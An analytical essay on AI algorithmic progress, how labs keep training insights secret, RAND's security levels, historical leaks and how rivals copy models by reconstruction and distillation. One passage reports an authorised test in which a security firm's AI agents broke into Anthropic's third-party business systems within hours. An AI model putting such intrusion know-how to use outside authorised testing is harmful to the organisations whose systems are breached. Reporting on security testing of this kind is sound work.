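Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described the sizes of improvements that leading developers find. In a passage that Byrnes (2026) quotes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he says that they often find gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10 times. A single tenfold gain is worth about thirteen of the small ones. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a rival that lacked an improvement could make up for it with extra computing power in the following times:

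| Improvement | Gain in efficiency | Time to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.2 times | 1.5 months |
| Medium | 2 times | 6 months |
| Very large | 10 times | 20 months |
| Transformer, at 2017 scale | 77 times | 3.1 years |

A developer that had kept the Transformer to itself in 2017 might have been about three years ahead in language modelling. Google's researchers published it instead. Most improvements are small, as Hanson said, but at least one in the past decade was large enough to give its discoverer a long lead.

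The results also undermine the argument that smooth progress means each insight is small, because one large insight can produce a smooth curve if its benefits grow with scale. The Transformer became more valuable each time developers used more computing power, so measured efficiency could keep rising for years without any new idea.

Byrnes thinks changes to the core learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer, have added less than a factor of ten since 2018. He takes this as modest support for his scenario, because it suggests researchers soon get close to the limit of any one approach. If so, a new approach would not need thousands of person-years of refinement.

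Other work gives more weight to gradual improvement. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined publicly known model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of training text from the same years. They trained small models on each combination and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had made training 12 times more efficient, while better designs had made it 3.7 times more efficient. Much of the work on data was collecting more text and filtering it better, which is closer to Hanson's long series of small advances than to a deep insight.

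Their comparison starts after the Transformer, so it leaves out the largest gain Gundlach and colleagues found. Patel and Han also warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, and that the main benefit of better designs was to make very large training runs possible. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows for both explanations, better data and a handful of changes that help more at larger scale.

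Neither experiment covers reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning was worth about a tenfold increase in computing power in the main phase of training, though these models cost more to run. Byrnes had put such methods in a separate category, as changes that measures of efficiency don't really capture. A reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objected that these methods should count as efficiency gains because they let a much smaller model match a larger one. If the reader is right, language models have had two large lumps of progress in less than a decade, which is close to the evidence Hanson said would count for more. But rivals soon had reasoning models too.

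### Why some insights favour large projects

An insight that is worth more at larger scale can widen a lead even if nobody keeps it secret. Suppose a leader has ten times as much computing power as a follower, and both learn a new method on the same day. If the method is worth a tenfold increase in computing power to the follower and a twentyfold increase to the leader, the leader's effective advantage rises from tenfold to twentyfold. If the method were worth the same to both, the advantage would stay tenfold.

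Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped large developers more than small ones. They estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have been worth a factor of 20 to someone training with only 10^16 operations, a tiny amount by current standards. That is less than the factor of 32 they attribute to ten years of better hardware.

An earlier analysis treated mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later estimates, of 7 times and 20 times at different scales, and in both the benefit grows with computing power. Forethought thinks the training behind reasoning models probably also works better at scale, but found no conclusive measurements.

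*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms improve AI only if a project has enough computing power to exploit them. Automated research could then greatly improve algorithms without improving capability as much. A project with a brilliant idea but little hardware would have to wait until it had more hardware, and its rivals could learn the idea in the meantime.

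Large projects may also be more likely to discover such insights. A method that looks mediocre in a small-scale test may turn out to be excellent in a large-scale one, and Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods hurt small models but help large ones. A researcher without a large cluster would have good reason to abandon such methods.

A project doesn't have to be the largest to benefit, though. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, while Meta used about 31 million hours on more powerful chips for a comparison model, Llama 3.1 405B. The methods that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale, so it needed a large cluster to benefit from them, but not one as large as Meta's.

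Growing computing power also makes it harder for one large project to stay ahead of others its own size. Forethought imagines that nobody had discovered the Transformer before 2026. At today's scale, a good Transformer would be 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM, and even a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient. Researchers with enough hardware could hardly miss an advantage that large once they tried the idea, so several projects would probably discover it independently.

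## Keeping an insight secret

An insight is harder to keep from rivals than a trained model. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, make up one very large file, which a developer can keep on a few guarded servers. A training method has to be shared with the people who use it, so it ends up in code, design documents, slides, chat messages and people's memories. It may also be short enough to explain in a sentence.

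*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 report from the American research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al.), defines algorithmic insights as "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how" that materially improve AI systems. The definition covers ways to train a model, improve it after the main phase of training, and run it more cheaply or get better answers from it. It includes the practical details as well as the idea, but excludes weights, raw data and general knowledge that is already public.

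A thief who steals a model's weights has a working model immediately, while one who steals an insight must still train a model with it, which takes computing power, data and skilled engineers. But the thief can reuse the insight in every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. A rival that learned this method before its publication would have gained no model, but could have greatly improved any language model it trained afterwards.

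Some insights are hard to steal because they are big, such as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. But the RAND team found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. The central idea of the Transformer, which may have been worth a three-year lead in 2017, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

How long a secret lasts also depends heavily on how many people know it. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance a year of giving it away, by accident or on purpose. The secret then has an 82% chance of lasting the year if 20 people know it, and a 13% chance if 200 do.

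### RAND's five security levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways in which an outsider or a disloyal employee might obtain an insight. Their categories include software flaws, stolen credentials, compromised suppliers, surveillance, physical entry, and the deception or recruitment of staff. They took 38 from an earlier RAND report on protecting weights and added six, mainly because people can pass on an insight by talking. The experts they consulted worried most about people, and thought that even amateurs could exploit several of the weaknesses, including badly configured systems and careless former employees.

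The team then describes five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. Each level also includes everything the lower levels require.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | How the developer divides knowledge | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Any employee can read anything | Very small |
| 2 | One skilled person with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Teams share sensitive work only with those who need it | Small |
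| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments with codewords, access lists and monitoring of what passes between them | Noticeable, with no personal devices or removable storage for AI research |
| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and the help of a state | Separate encryption keys for each compartment | Large, with rules on travel, publications and places of work, and a duty to report relationships |
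| 5 | A thousand specialists with several years and up to $1 billion | Physically isolated compartments, with nobody working in more than one of the most sensitive | Severe, with no remote work, restricted travel and possibly housing on site |

The main principle behind the levels is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. The report illustrates this with an imaginary company that has found a much cheaper way to train models. Dr. Chen, a researcher who selects training data, needs to know how well the method works with different kinds of data.

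Suppose an employee asks about her company's training method. With no security, a colleague pastes the whole method into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the head of the training team sends her a summary. At level 3, someone with access writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the company logs its transfer. At level 4, two people must approve the request, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the training method. Administrators without technical access pass on her question, and two people bring back the answer on a physical storage device.

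Dr. Chen gets an answer at every level, but she loses the chance to read the full method and notice something she hadn't thought to ask about.

Keeping an insight from most rival companies would take about level 3 security, which covers industrial espionage as well as insiders. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a developer could reach that level and still work much like other security-conscious companies. Keeping an insight from a determined state would take level 4 or 5, and some of those measures may be impossible without a government's help. Secure buildings and staff vetting can also take years to set up, so a project that waited to start on them until it had made a great discovery would be too late to protect it from such a state.

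These levels are expert judgements, and the report does not measure how much any of them reduces leaks. Most of the study's twenty participants were security specialists and only one had expertise in AI research, so the estimates of how much secrecy burdens researchers are probably less reliable than the estimates of what attackers can do. The experts mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2. They disagreed about whether the stricter measures were worth their cost, though both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive.

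### What dividing knowledge costs

Dividing a secret into compartments can greatly reduce the chance that it leaks. In the earlier example, 200 people each have a 1% chance a year of giving the secret away. If all of them know the whole method, there is an 87% chance that it leaks within a year. If the project instead splits the method into five parts, each known to a separate team of 40, a rival might need all five. Each part then has a 33% chance of leaking within a year, but the chance that all five leak is only 0.4%.

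In practice, somebody has to know how the parts fit together. If ten managers know the whole method, the chance of a complete leak rises to about 10%, which is still far below 87%, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from those ten people. The calculation also assumes that one part is useless to a rival. This is often false, because a single sentence about which approach worked could save a rival months of failed experiments.

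Compartmentalization prevents people in different compartments from combining their ideas. Suppose a project has 100 ideas and any two of them might work well together, which makes 4,950 pairs. If it divides the ideas equally among five teams that don't talk to each other, only 950 of those pairs, or 19%, are in the same team. For combinations of three ideas, the share falls to 3.5%. The real loss would be smaller, because a sensible project puts closely related ideas in the same team and lets teams share summaries. But a cascade of advances often depends on links that nobody planned, so a project that needs a cascade to pull ahead could slow its own progress by guarding each step too closely.

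The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, faced the same tradeoff. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each person to know only what their own job required. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, persuaded him to let the scientists there discuss the whole problem. The physicist Richard Feynman later described a group of young technicians at Los Alamos who did calculations without knowing their purpose. They solved three problems in nine months, then nine in three months after Oppenheimer got permission to tell them what they were working on. This is one man's recollection, and the group also changed its methods, though Feynman said the technicians invented some of the improvements themselves once they understood the goal.

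The model of leaks between a leader and a follower shows when compartments are worth the slowdown they cause in research. Suppose the leader's capability grows at a rate of 2 a year and the follower's own research adds 1.5 a year. With a leak rate of 2 a year, the leader ends up 1.25 times as capable as the follower. Compartments that halved the leak rate would raise this ratio to 1.5 if they didn't slow the leader's research. If they slowed it by an eighth, the ratio would be 1.25, the same as without compartments.

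A project with a much larger advantage can tolerate more of the slowdown that secrecy causes. If the leader's capability grows at 11.5 a year and the follower's own research still adds 1.5, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's settles at 6. Halving the leak rate would raise that ratio to 9.6, even if it slowed the leader by an eighth. Secrecy would stop widening the lead only if it slowed the leader by more than 40%. A project therefore has little reason to compartmentalize its research strictly while competitors are close, but a strong reason once it begins to pull ahead. If projects respond to these incentives, leaks may slow just as a lead starts to widen.

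AI that does research could make insights easier to keep secret, because fewer people would need to know each one. One AI system could also read the work of every compartment and find combinations of ideas that separate teams would miss. But that system would then hold all the knowledge that the compartments were meant to keep apart. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues already warn that a company's internal AI tools may show employees material they aren't allowed to see.

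### Secrets that leaked and secrets that others rediscovered

In early 1939, soon after the discovery of nuclear fission, the physicist Leo Szilard realised that it might make a bomb possible if a splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others. He asked colleagues in the United States, Britain and France not to publish their results because he feared Nazi Germany would use them. Niels Bohr objected that secrecy had no place in physics. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris, which was doing the same experiments, refused and published in March and April 1939. In April, German physicists alerted their government to the possibility of a chain reaction.

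Szilard's attempt failed because several groups were close to the same result and any one of them could reveal it. He had more success in 1940, when American physicists began to withhold papers on fission. Enrico Fermi withheld measurements showing that graphite could work in a reactor. In early 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe wrongly concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, and the German project chose heavy water, which was much harder to get. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, since the German project had many other difficulties. But if Fermi had published his figures, they would at least have shown that something was wrong with Bothe's.

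A sudden stop in publication can also reveal secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had vanished from Western journals. He inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

By then the Soviet Union was also getting information from spies. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at Los Alamos, separately gave it details of the plutonium bomb in 1944 and 1945. Fuchs worked on the theory of how to detonate it, so even Groves's strict rule would have let him know the most important part. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, four years after the first American test. By common estimates, espionage saved it one or two years. Knowing the design did not close the gap at once, because the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors and processing plants.

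Public-key cryptography is a closer parallel to an algorithmic insight, because using it takes little more than paper and a computer. It lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle, but he didn't have a practical method. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973, soon after hearing about the problem, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974.

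GCHQ kept all this secret until 1997. But Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who didn't know about GCHQ's work, published the general idea and a method like Williamson's in 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially the same method as Cocks's in 1977. So GCHQ kept the secret for 27 years but was ahead of the public by only about six years on the general idea, four on Cocks's method and two on Williamson's.

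The story also illustrates how compartments can hinder research. Cocks had studied number theory, which Ellis had not, and he made his discovery because a colleague told him about Ellis's problem. If GCHQ had restricted the problem to Ellis's section, it might not have found a practical method.

Rediscovery sometimes takes much longer. Researchers at IBM knew in 1974 of a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept it secret at the request of the US National Security Agency. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the method in 1990. Some secret discoveries may never have been rediscovered, and historians would not know about them. The famous cases may therefore make independent discovery look quicker and more common than it is.

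Independent discovery limits what even perfect security can achieve. Suppose a secret takes a year to leak on average, and a rival would take four years on average to find it independently. If the chance of each event stays constant over time, the discoverer can expect to have the insight to itself for about ten months. Preventing all leaks would extend this to four years. If a rival would take only six months on average to find it, the discoverer can expect four months with ordinary leaks and six with none. Secrecy therefore helps most with insights that nobody else is close to finding, and it adds little when several groups are working on the same problem, as they were in 1939.

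Companies value secrecy highly even though it seldom lasts. In 2000, Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh published a survey of 1,478 research laboratories belonging to American manufacturers. On average, respondents said secrecy had effectively protected the gains from 51% of their new products and 51% of their new manufacturing processes. For patents, the figures were 35% and 23%. A patent requires the inventor to publish how the invention works. Outsiders can usually buy and examine a product but not a process, and training methods are more like processes in this respect.

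These figures show what managers believed, not how long their secrets lasted. Mansfield's survey found that technical details leaked within about a year. The two results are compatible, because a year may be long enough for a manufacturer to win customers and recover its costs. To create a local takeoff, an AI project would also have to make its next advance within that year.

### Secrecy at AI developers

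In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that leading American developers protected their insights no better than ordinary start-ups did. He said thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, although perhaps only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough. He expected the key advances behind human-level AI to leak to China within 12 to 24 months unless security improved. He thought keeping them secret could be worth as much as a tenfold or hundredfold advantage in computing power.

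Aschenbrenner accepted that better security might slow a developer by something like 10%. He thought this worthwhile for the United States, because working at 90% speed with the secrets kept is better than working at full speed with everything stolen. But a developer that tightened security alone would lose ground to its American competitors, so he wanted all of them to do it. His argument is strong if a 10% slowdown is enough to achieve nearly complete secrecy. The RAND report suggests that protection against a leading state would slow a developer considerably more, because it would change where researchers live, whom they talk to and what they can read.

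The two years he allowed have passed, but nobody outside the developers and intelligence agencies can tell whether his prediction came true. A rival that makes a similar advance may have stolen it, read about it, hired someone who knew it or found it independently. Two incidents in the autumn of 2026 partly show how well developers protect what they know.

The first was at OpenAI. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the company found a hidden audio recorder on September 30, and the authorities arrested one of its engineers on October 9. Prosecutors accuse him of planting it, though he is presumed innocent, and the court documents do not describe how he might have planned to use any recordings. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises the Justice Department's announcement,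 adds that the room was for executives, that the device had been there for about two days and that its contents were encrypted.

OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. A microphone in a meeting room would be unlikely to pick up any of these, but it could record people discussing which research directions were working, and that could be valuable to a rival. OpenAI's statement doesn't settle whether the recorder captured such a discussion. The case shows that a developer can discover such a device quickly, but not how many others it has missed.

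The second incident was at Anthropic, which the security start-up Cathedral tested under a programme that invites outsiders to look for weaknesses (Chowdhary 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Cathedral's AI agents got in through business software from other suppliers. Cathedral's draft report says the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic says they reached only a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, and no model weights, source code or customer conversations.

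Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and given up (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating what the findings mean for national security and of not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral says it looked at as little data as possible.

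Both accounts fit the idea that an insight is harder to guard than a model. The agents reached some of the places where employees talk about their work, but they did not get the weights or the code, which a developer can keep in a few well-defended places. Chowdhary does not report whether the messages explained any technique, so there is no evidence that an insight leaked. The incident suggests that a capable outsider could have read some internal discussions at a leading developer, at least briefly, but it does not show that a rival has done so.

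The incident also suggests that RAND's security levels may soon need adjusting, because they define attackers by their number of people, time and budget. If AI agents can do in hours what used to take skilled people weeks, a small group could mount attacks that once needed a large one, and a developer would need a higher level of security to keep the same secrets. AI can help defenders too, and OpenAI says it used its own models to work out where the recorder had come from. But better software gives only limited protection to an insight that an employee can remember and repeat.

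## Copying a rival from what it releases

Security protects what a developer tries to hide, but a developer that wants customers or recognition has to show people what its AI can do. Rivals can learn from this without recruiting or hacking anyone. They may reconstruct the insight by working out how the developer got a result and building their own version. Or they may use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of the developer's model.

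A release helps rivals reconstruct a breakthrough even if the developer explains very little, because it proves that the result is possible. A rival that would not have gambled on a speculative idea can now justify putting a large team on it. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after Roger Bannister's running record, which others soon matched once he had shown it could be done.

A release also narrows the search. Suppose a project is considering ten approaches, exactly one of which works, and each takes two months to test. If the project tests them one at a time, it takes 11 months on average to find the one that works. If a rival's announcement rules out eight, the average falls to three months.

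### Rebuilding AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had tried for decades to predict that shape from its sequence. In CASP, a contest held every two years, research groups test their methods on proteins whose shapes are not yet public. In late 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 did far better than any other entry. DeepMind described its general approach at the contest's conference but did not publish the method.

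Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five things that the conference revealed:

- AlphaFold 2 started from the sequences of related proteins, where earlier programs had used statistics that summarised them.
- It used attention, the mechanism at the heart of the Transformer, to relate distant parts of the chain.
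- It passed information back and forth between the sequence and a map of the distances between its parts.
- It then adjusted the positions of the atoms directly.
- DeepMind had trained all of this as one system, from the final shape back to the original sequence.

The detailed architecture and the training techniques stayed secret.

Baek's team tried many ways of combining these features. Their first success was a network with two tracks, one for the sequence and one for the distance map. It was considerably better than the team's previous program, which had come second to AlphaFold 2 in the contest. They then added a third track for positions in space, so that the network could work on all three at once. DeepMind's design processed positions only after it had finished with the other two.

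The team called the result RoseTTAFold. A public testing service began scoring it in May 2021, less than six months after the conference. The paper came out on July 15, about seven months after the conference and on the same day DeepMind published its own method.

RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2 but did not match it. Its average TM-score on the contest's proteins was 80.3%, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. The TM-score measures how well a predicted shape fits the real one, and Epoch AI read these figures off a chart. Epoch AI also estimates that training RoseTTAFold took about half as much computing power as training AlphaFold 2.

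Baek and colleagues suggested that limited hardware might explain some of the remaining gap between RoseTTAFold and DeepMind's system. DeepMind had reported using several chips for days on a single prediction, while RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one chip for most proteins, after a search of about an hour and a half. The team may therefore have trailed partly because it lacked hardware rather than knowledge.

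The case is strong evidence that a skilled rival can rebuild most of an advance from a conference talk. But this rival was the runner-up and had its own software and years of experience. A weaker group might have learned little from the talk. DeepMind published before the rival had gained the last ten points, so nobody knows how long that would have taken.

### How rivals reproduced reasoning models

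OpenAI revealed less about its first reasoning model, o1, which it announced on September 12, 2024. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), gave the general method as large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. This had taught o1 to make better use of its "chain of thought", the text in which it works through a problem before answering.

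OpenAI also published a few complete chains of thought and two charts showing that accuracy rose steadily as the model got more of this training or more time to think. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o had solved 12%. Rivals now knew roughly which method worked, how much it improved results, and that more computing power would probably improve them further.

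OpenAI did not explain how it rewarded o1 during training or what problems it trained the model on. It also hid the raw chains of thought from users, who saw only a summary written by the model. Its reasons included "competitive advantage" and wanting to keep the reasoning in a form it could monitor. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison interpreted the first reason to mean that OpenAI didn't want others to train on the reasoning it had paid to develop.

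Imitators appeared within weeks. By late November, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) had compared five attempts by other groups and two of their own in *O1 Replication Journey*. They scored each attempt out of 100 for how openly its makers had explained it. None of the other groups' attempts scored above 33, and one scored zero, while the team gave its own work the highest marks. Some of the imitators were at least as secretive as OpenAI, so it is hard to know how they built their versions.

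One of the five was a preview of DeepSeek's reasoning model. The full version, DeepSeek-R1, followed in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's announcement. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared it with the December 2024 version of o1. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for o1. It was slightly behind on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%) and well behind on short factual questions (30.1% against 47.0%).

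DeepSeek's central idea was to take a strong language model, give it problems whose answers a computer could check, and reward it for correct answers in the required format. The first version was trained only this way, without being shown how to reason, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reasoning training for R1 cost about $294,000 at assumed rental prices, not counting the much larger cost of the underlying language model.

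The idea was harder to find than to state. DeepSeek had also tried rewarding individual reasoning steps and using a tree search like AlphaGo's, which explores many possible continuations, but it could not get either to work well at scale. Huang and colleagues had built their first attempt around tree search and suspected that o1 relied partly on better search. OpenAI's announcement had narrowed the possibilities, but capable researchers could still spend months on the wrong approach.

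DeepSeek then removed most of the guesswork for everyone else by publishing its method, its failed attempts and the model's weights. Subbarao Kambhampati, a scientist who reviewed the paper, said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" (Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*).

Some rivals may have been much faster. Epoch AI has heard "through word of mouth" that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of the o1 announcement, and it finds this hearsay believable. Even if it is true, OpenAI was probably more than two weeks ahead, because it must have had o1 working for some time before announcing it. For the same reason, the four months that DeepSeek took understate OpenAI's lead.

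Copying in both cases was still faster than the leaks Mansfield found among manufacturers. If an insight took four months on average to reach a rival, the leak rate would be 3 a year, compared with about 1 a year for the manufacturers. In the earlier model with β at 0.5, small leads would then widen only if capability doubled in less than 1.4 months, compared with 4.2 months at the manufacturers' leak rate.

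That probably overstates how quickly followers can catch up. As with rediscovered secrets, the known cases are likely to be the quick ones, and in both of these cases the delay is measured from when the leader chose to announce its work.

### How distillation works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of Australia is", a good model might give "Canberra" 90%, "Sydney" 7%, "Melbourne" 2% and all other tokens combined 1%.

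Researchers at Google developed the original form of distillation in 2015. It trains one model, the student, to reproduce all the probabilities of another, the teacher. If p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x and q(x) is the student's, training adjusts the student to minimise

−Σ p(x) log q(x),

where the sum runs over every token. The total is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. From this one example, the student learns the right answer and also that Sydney is a more tempting mistake than Melbourne.

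A rival normally gets only the text, so it sees the word "Canberra" and none of the percentages. It can still train the student to make that text more likely, by minimising −log q(x) for each token x the teacher wrote. Averaged over enough samples, this is equivalent to the first formula, but it takes many more samples because the teacher would write "Melbourne" only about once in fifty attempts.

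Most of what people now call distillation is training one model on text that another generated. Toner (2026) described it in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* as prompting one model to produce training data for another. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Google's Gemini Flash models, for example, are distilled from larger Gemini models.

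DeepSeek used its own reasoning model as a teacher in the same way. It collected problems, had a version of the model write several solutions to each, and kept only those that were correct and readable. After adding some examples of writing and other general tasks, it had about 800,000 samples, which it used to further train several smaller models that other companies had built.

The samples averaged 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion in all. DeepSeek had trained its own underlying language model on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 3,000 times as many. Epoch AI states that these students learned from the full probabilities, but Guo and colleagues describe only fine-tuning on text samples, which a rival with nothing but the text could also have done.

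The table gives results for student models based on Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. MATH-500 is a set of competition math problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 671 billion, with 37 billion in use for each token | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
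| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept most of the teacher's ability with about a twentieth of its parameters. Smaller students lost more, especially on the harder tests. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored 9.3% on the AIME and 49.9% on GPQA Diamond. Even the smallest student easily beat GPT-4o on the AIME, but it did much worse than GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, whose science questions depend more on knowledge. Small models seem to learn careful reasoning more easily than a large body of facts.

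DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could do as well if it was trained directly with reinforcement learning. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model this way for more than 10,000 steps, without a teacher. That model scored 47.0% on the AIME, while the distilled model of the same size scored 72.6%. For a developer with only a medium-sized model, good answers from a stronger model were more useful than knowing how its maker had trained it.

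### How much distillation saves

These results don't directly show how much computing power a rival saves across all of a model's abilities. In April 2026 Epoch AI tried to estimate this from several kinds of evidence. The estimated saving for the Qwen students in the main phase of training was a factor of a hundred or more based on MATH, but only several-fold based on GPQA. Epoch AI suspected that individual tests could be misleading, particularly since developers can choose training examples that resemble the test questions.

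Broader comparisons gave smaller figures. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. But its developers used other methods besides distillation, so sixfold is an upper limit on the gain from distillation here. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on some tests, especially those that rely heavily on factual recall.

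Epoch AI concluded that distillation can probably make training several times more efficient, but called its own evidence patchy. Some of the figures measure savings in data and others measure savings in parameters, and neither converts neatly into computing power. Epoch AI guessed that distillation would narrow a tenfold gap in computing power without closing it.

### The accusations of 2026

The American developers say that Chinese rivals have been distilling their models on a large scale. In a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives in February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American developers (Taipei Times (2026)). According to Just Security, OpenAI alleged in the memo that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models automatically and had used third-party services to get around OpenAI's restrictions.

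Anthropic published the most detailed account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), later that month. Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China. It accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | What it allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|
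| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, and image recognition |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools by AI agents |

Anthropic says that it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and other data, some of which matched individual staff at the companies. It also says that it caught MiniMax's campaign in progress, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. If this is right, a distiller can start copying a model almost as soon as it comes out, although it must still train its own model on the results.

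The three campaigns differ greatly in how much they could have achieved. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggested that each exchange might contain about 10,000 tokens, and Epoch AI used this figure to estimate that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens. That is over twenty times as much as DeepSeek used to train its Qwen students, and Lambert thought that was enough to meaningfully improve a model. At the same rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 1.5 billion tokens, about a third of what it used for those students.

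Before the 2026 accusations, DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge, but only for R1. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, the company's researchers said that R1's success had not depended on training on rivals' outputs (Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*). Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some web pages in the training data contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, but say they did not include these deliberately.

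Outsiders can't check Anthropic's evidence, because most of it is in the company's private records. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with the three companies and supports American limits on selling advanced chips to China. It argues that the rapid progress of Chinese developers depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Some outside evidence points to copying, such as unusual words and phrases that two developers' models share, but Epoch AI doesn't know how much weight to give it. Epoch AI has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's own models may have learned from DeepSeek's data.

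Helen Toner, who leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, told the Senate in April 2026 that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models. But she thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason they could follow so quickly, and said that nobody could tell from public information how much it helped. She said distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but can't be used to steal a whole model, and she stressed that Chinese researchers were innovative in their own right.

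The accusations also raise the question of which kinds of copying count as fraud. Developers have long disagreed about which kinds are standard practice (Lichtenberg, 2026). DeepSeek's licence lets anyone train new models on R1's outputs (*DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*), while Anthropic's terms forbid what it says the three companies did.

### A capability without the insight behind it

Distillation transfers some of what a model can do, but not the knowledge of how to build it. A company could have fine-tuned a model on R1's solutions and sold a good reasoning model without knowing that R1 had learned by trial and error. To go further than R1, it would have had to find out how R1 was trained, collect suitable problems and run the training itself. Baek's team, by contrast, had to understand why its network worked to build it, and could then keep improving it.

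Huang and colleagues warned that groups that rely on distillation can never do better than their teacher model, and that they will fall behind groups that have mastered the underlying methods. This is too strong for groups that use distillation only as a first step. Guo and colleagues expected that reinforcement learning could make their distilled models substantially better. But a developer that adds reinforcement learning needs the insight that distillation had let it do without. Guo and colleagues also thought that progress at the frontier might still require stronger underlying models and more reinforcement learning.

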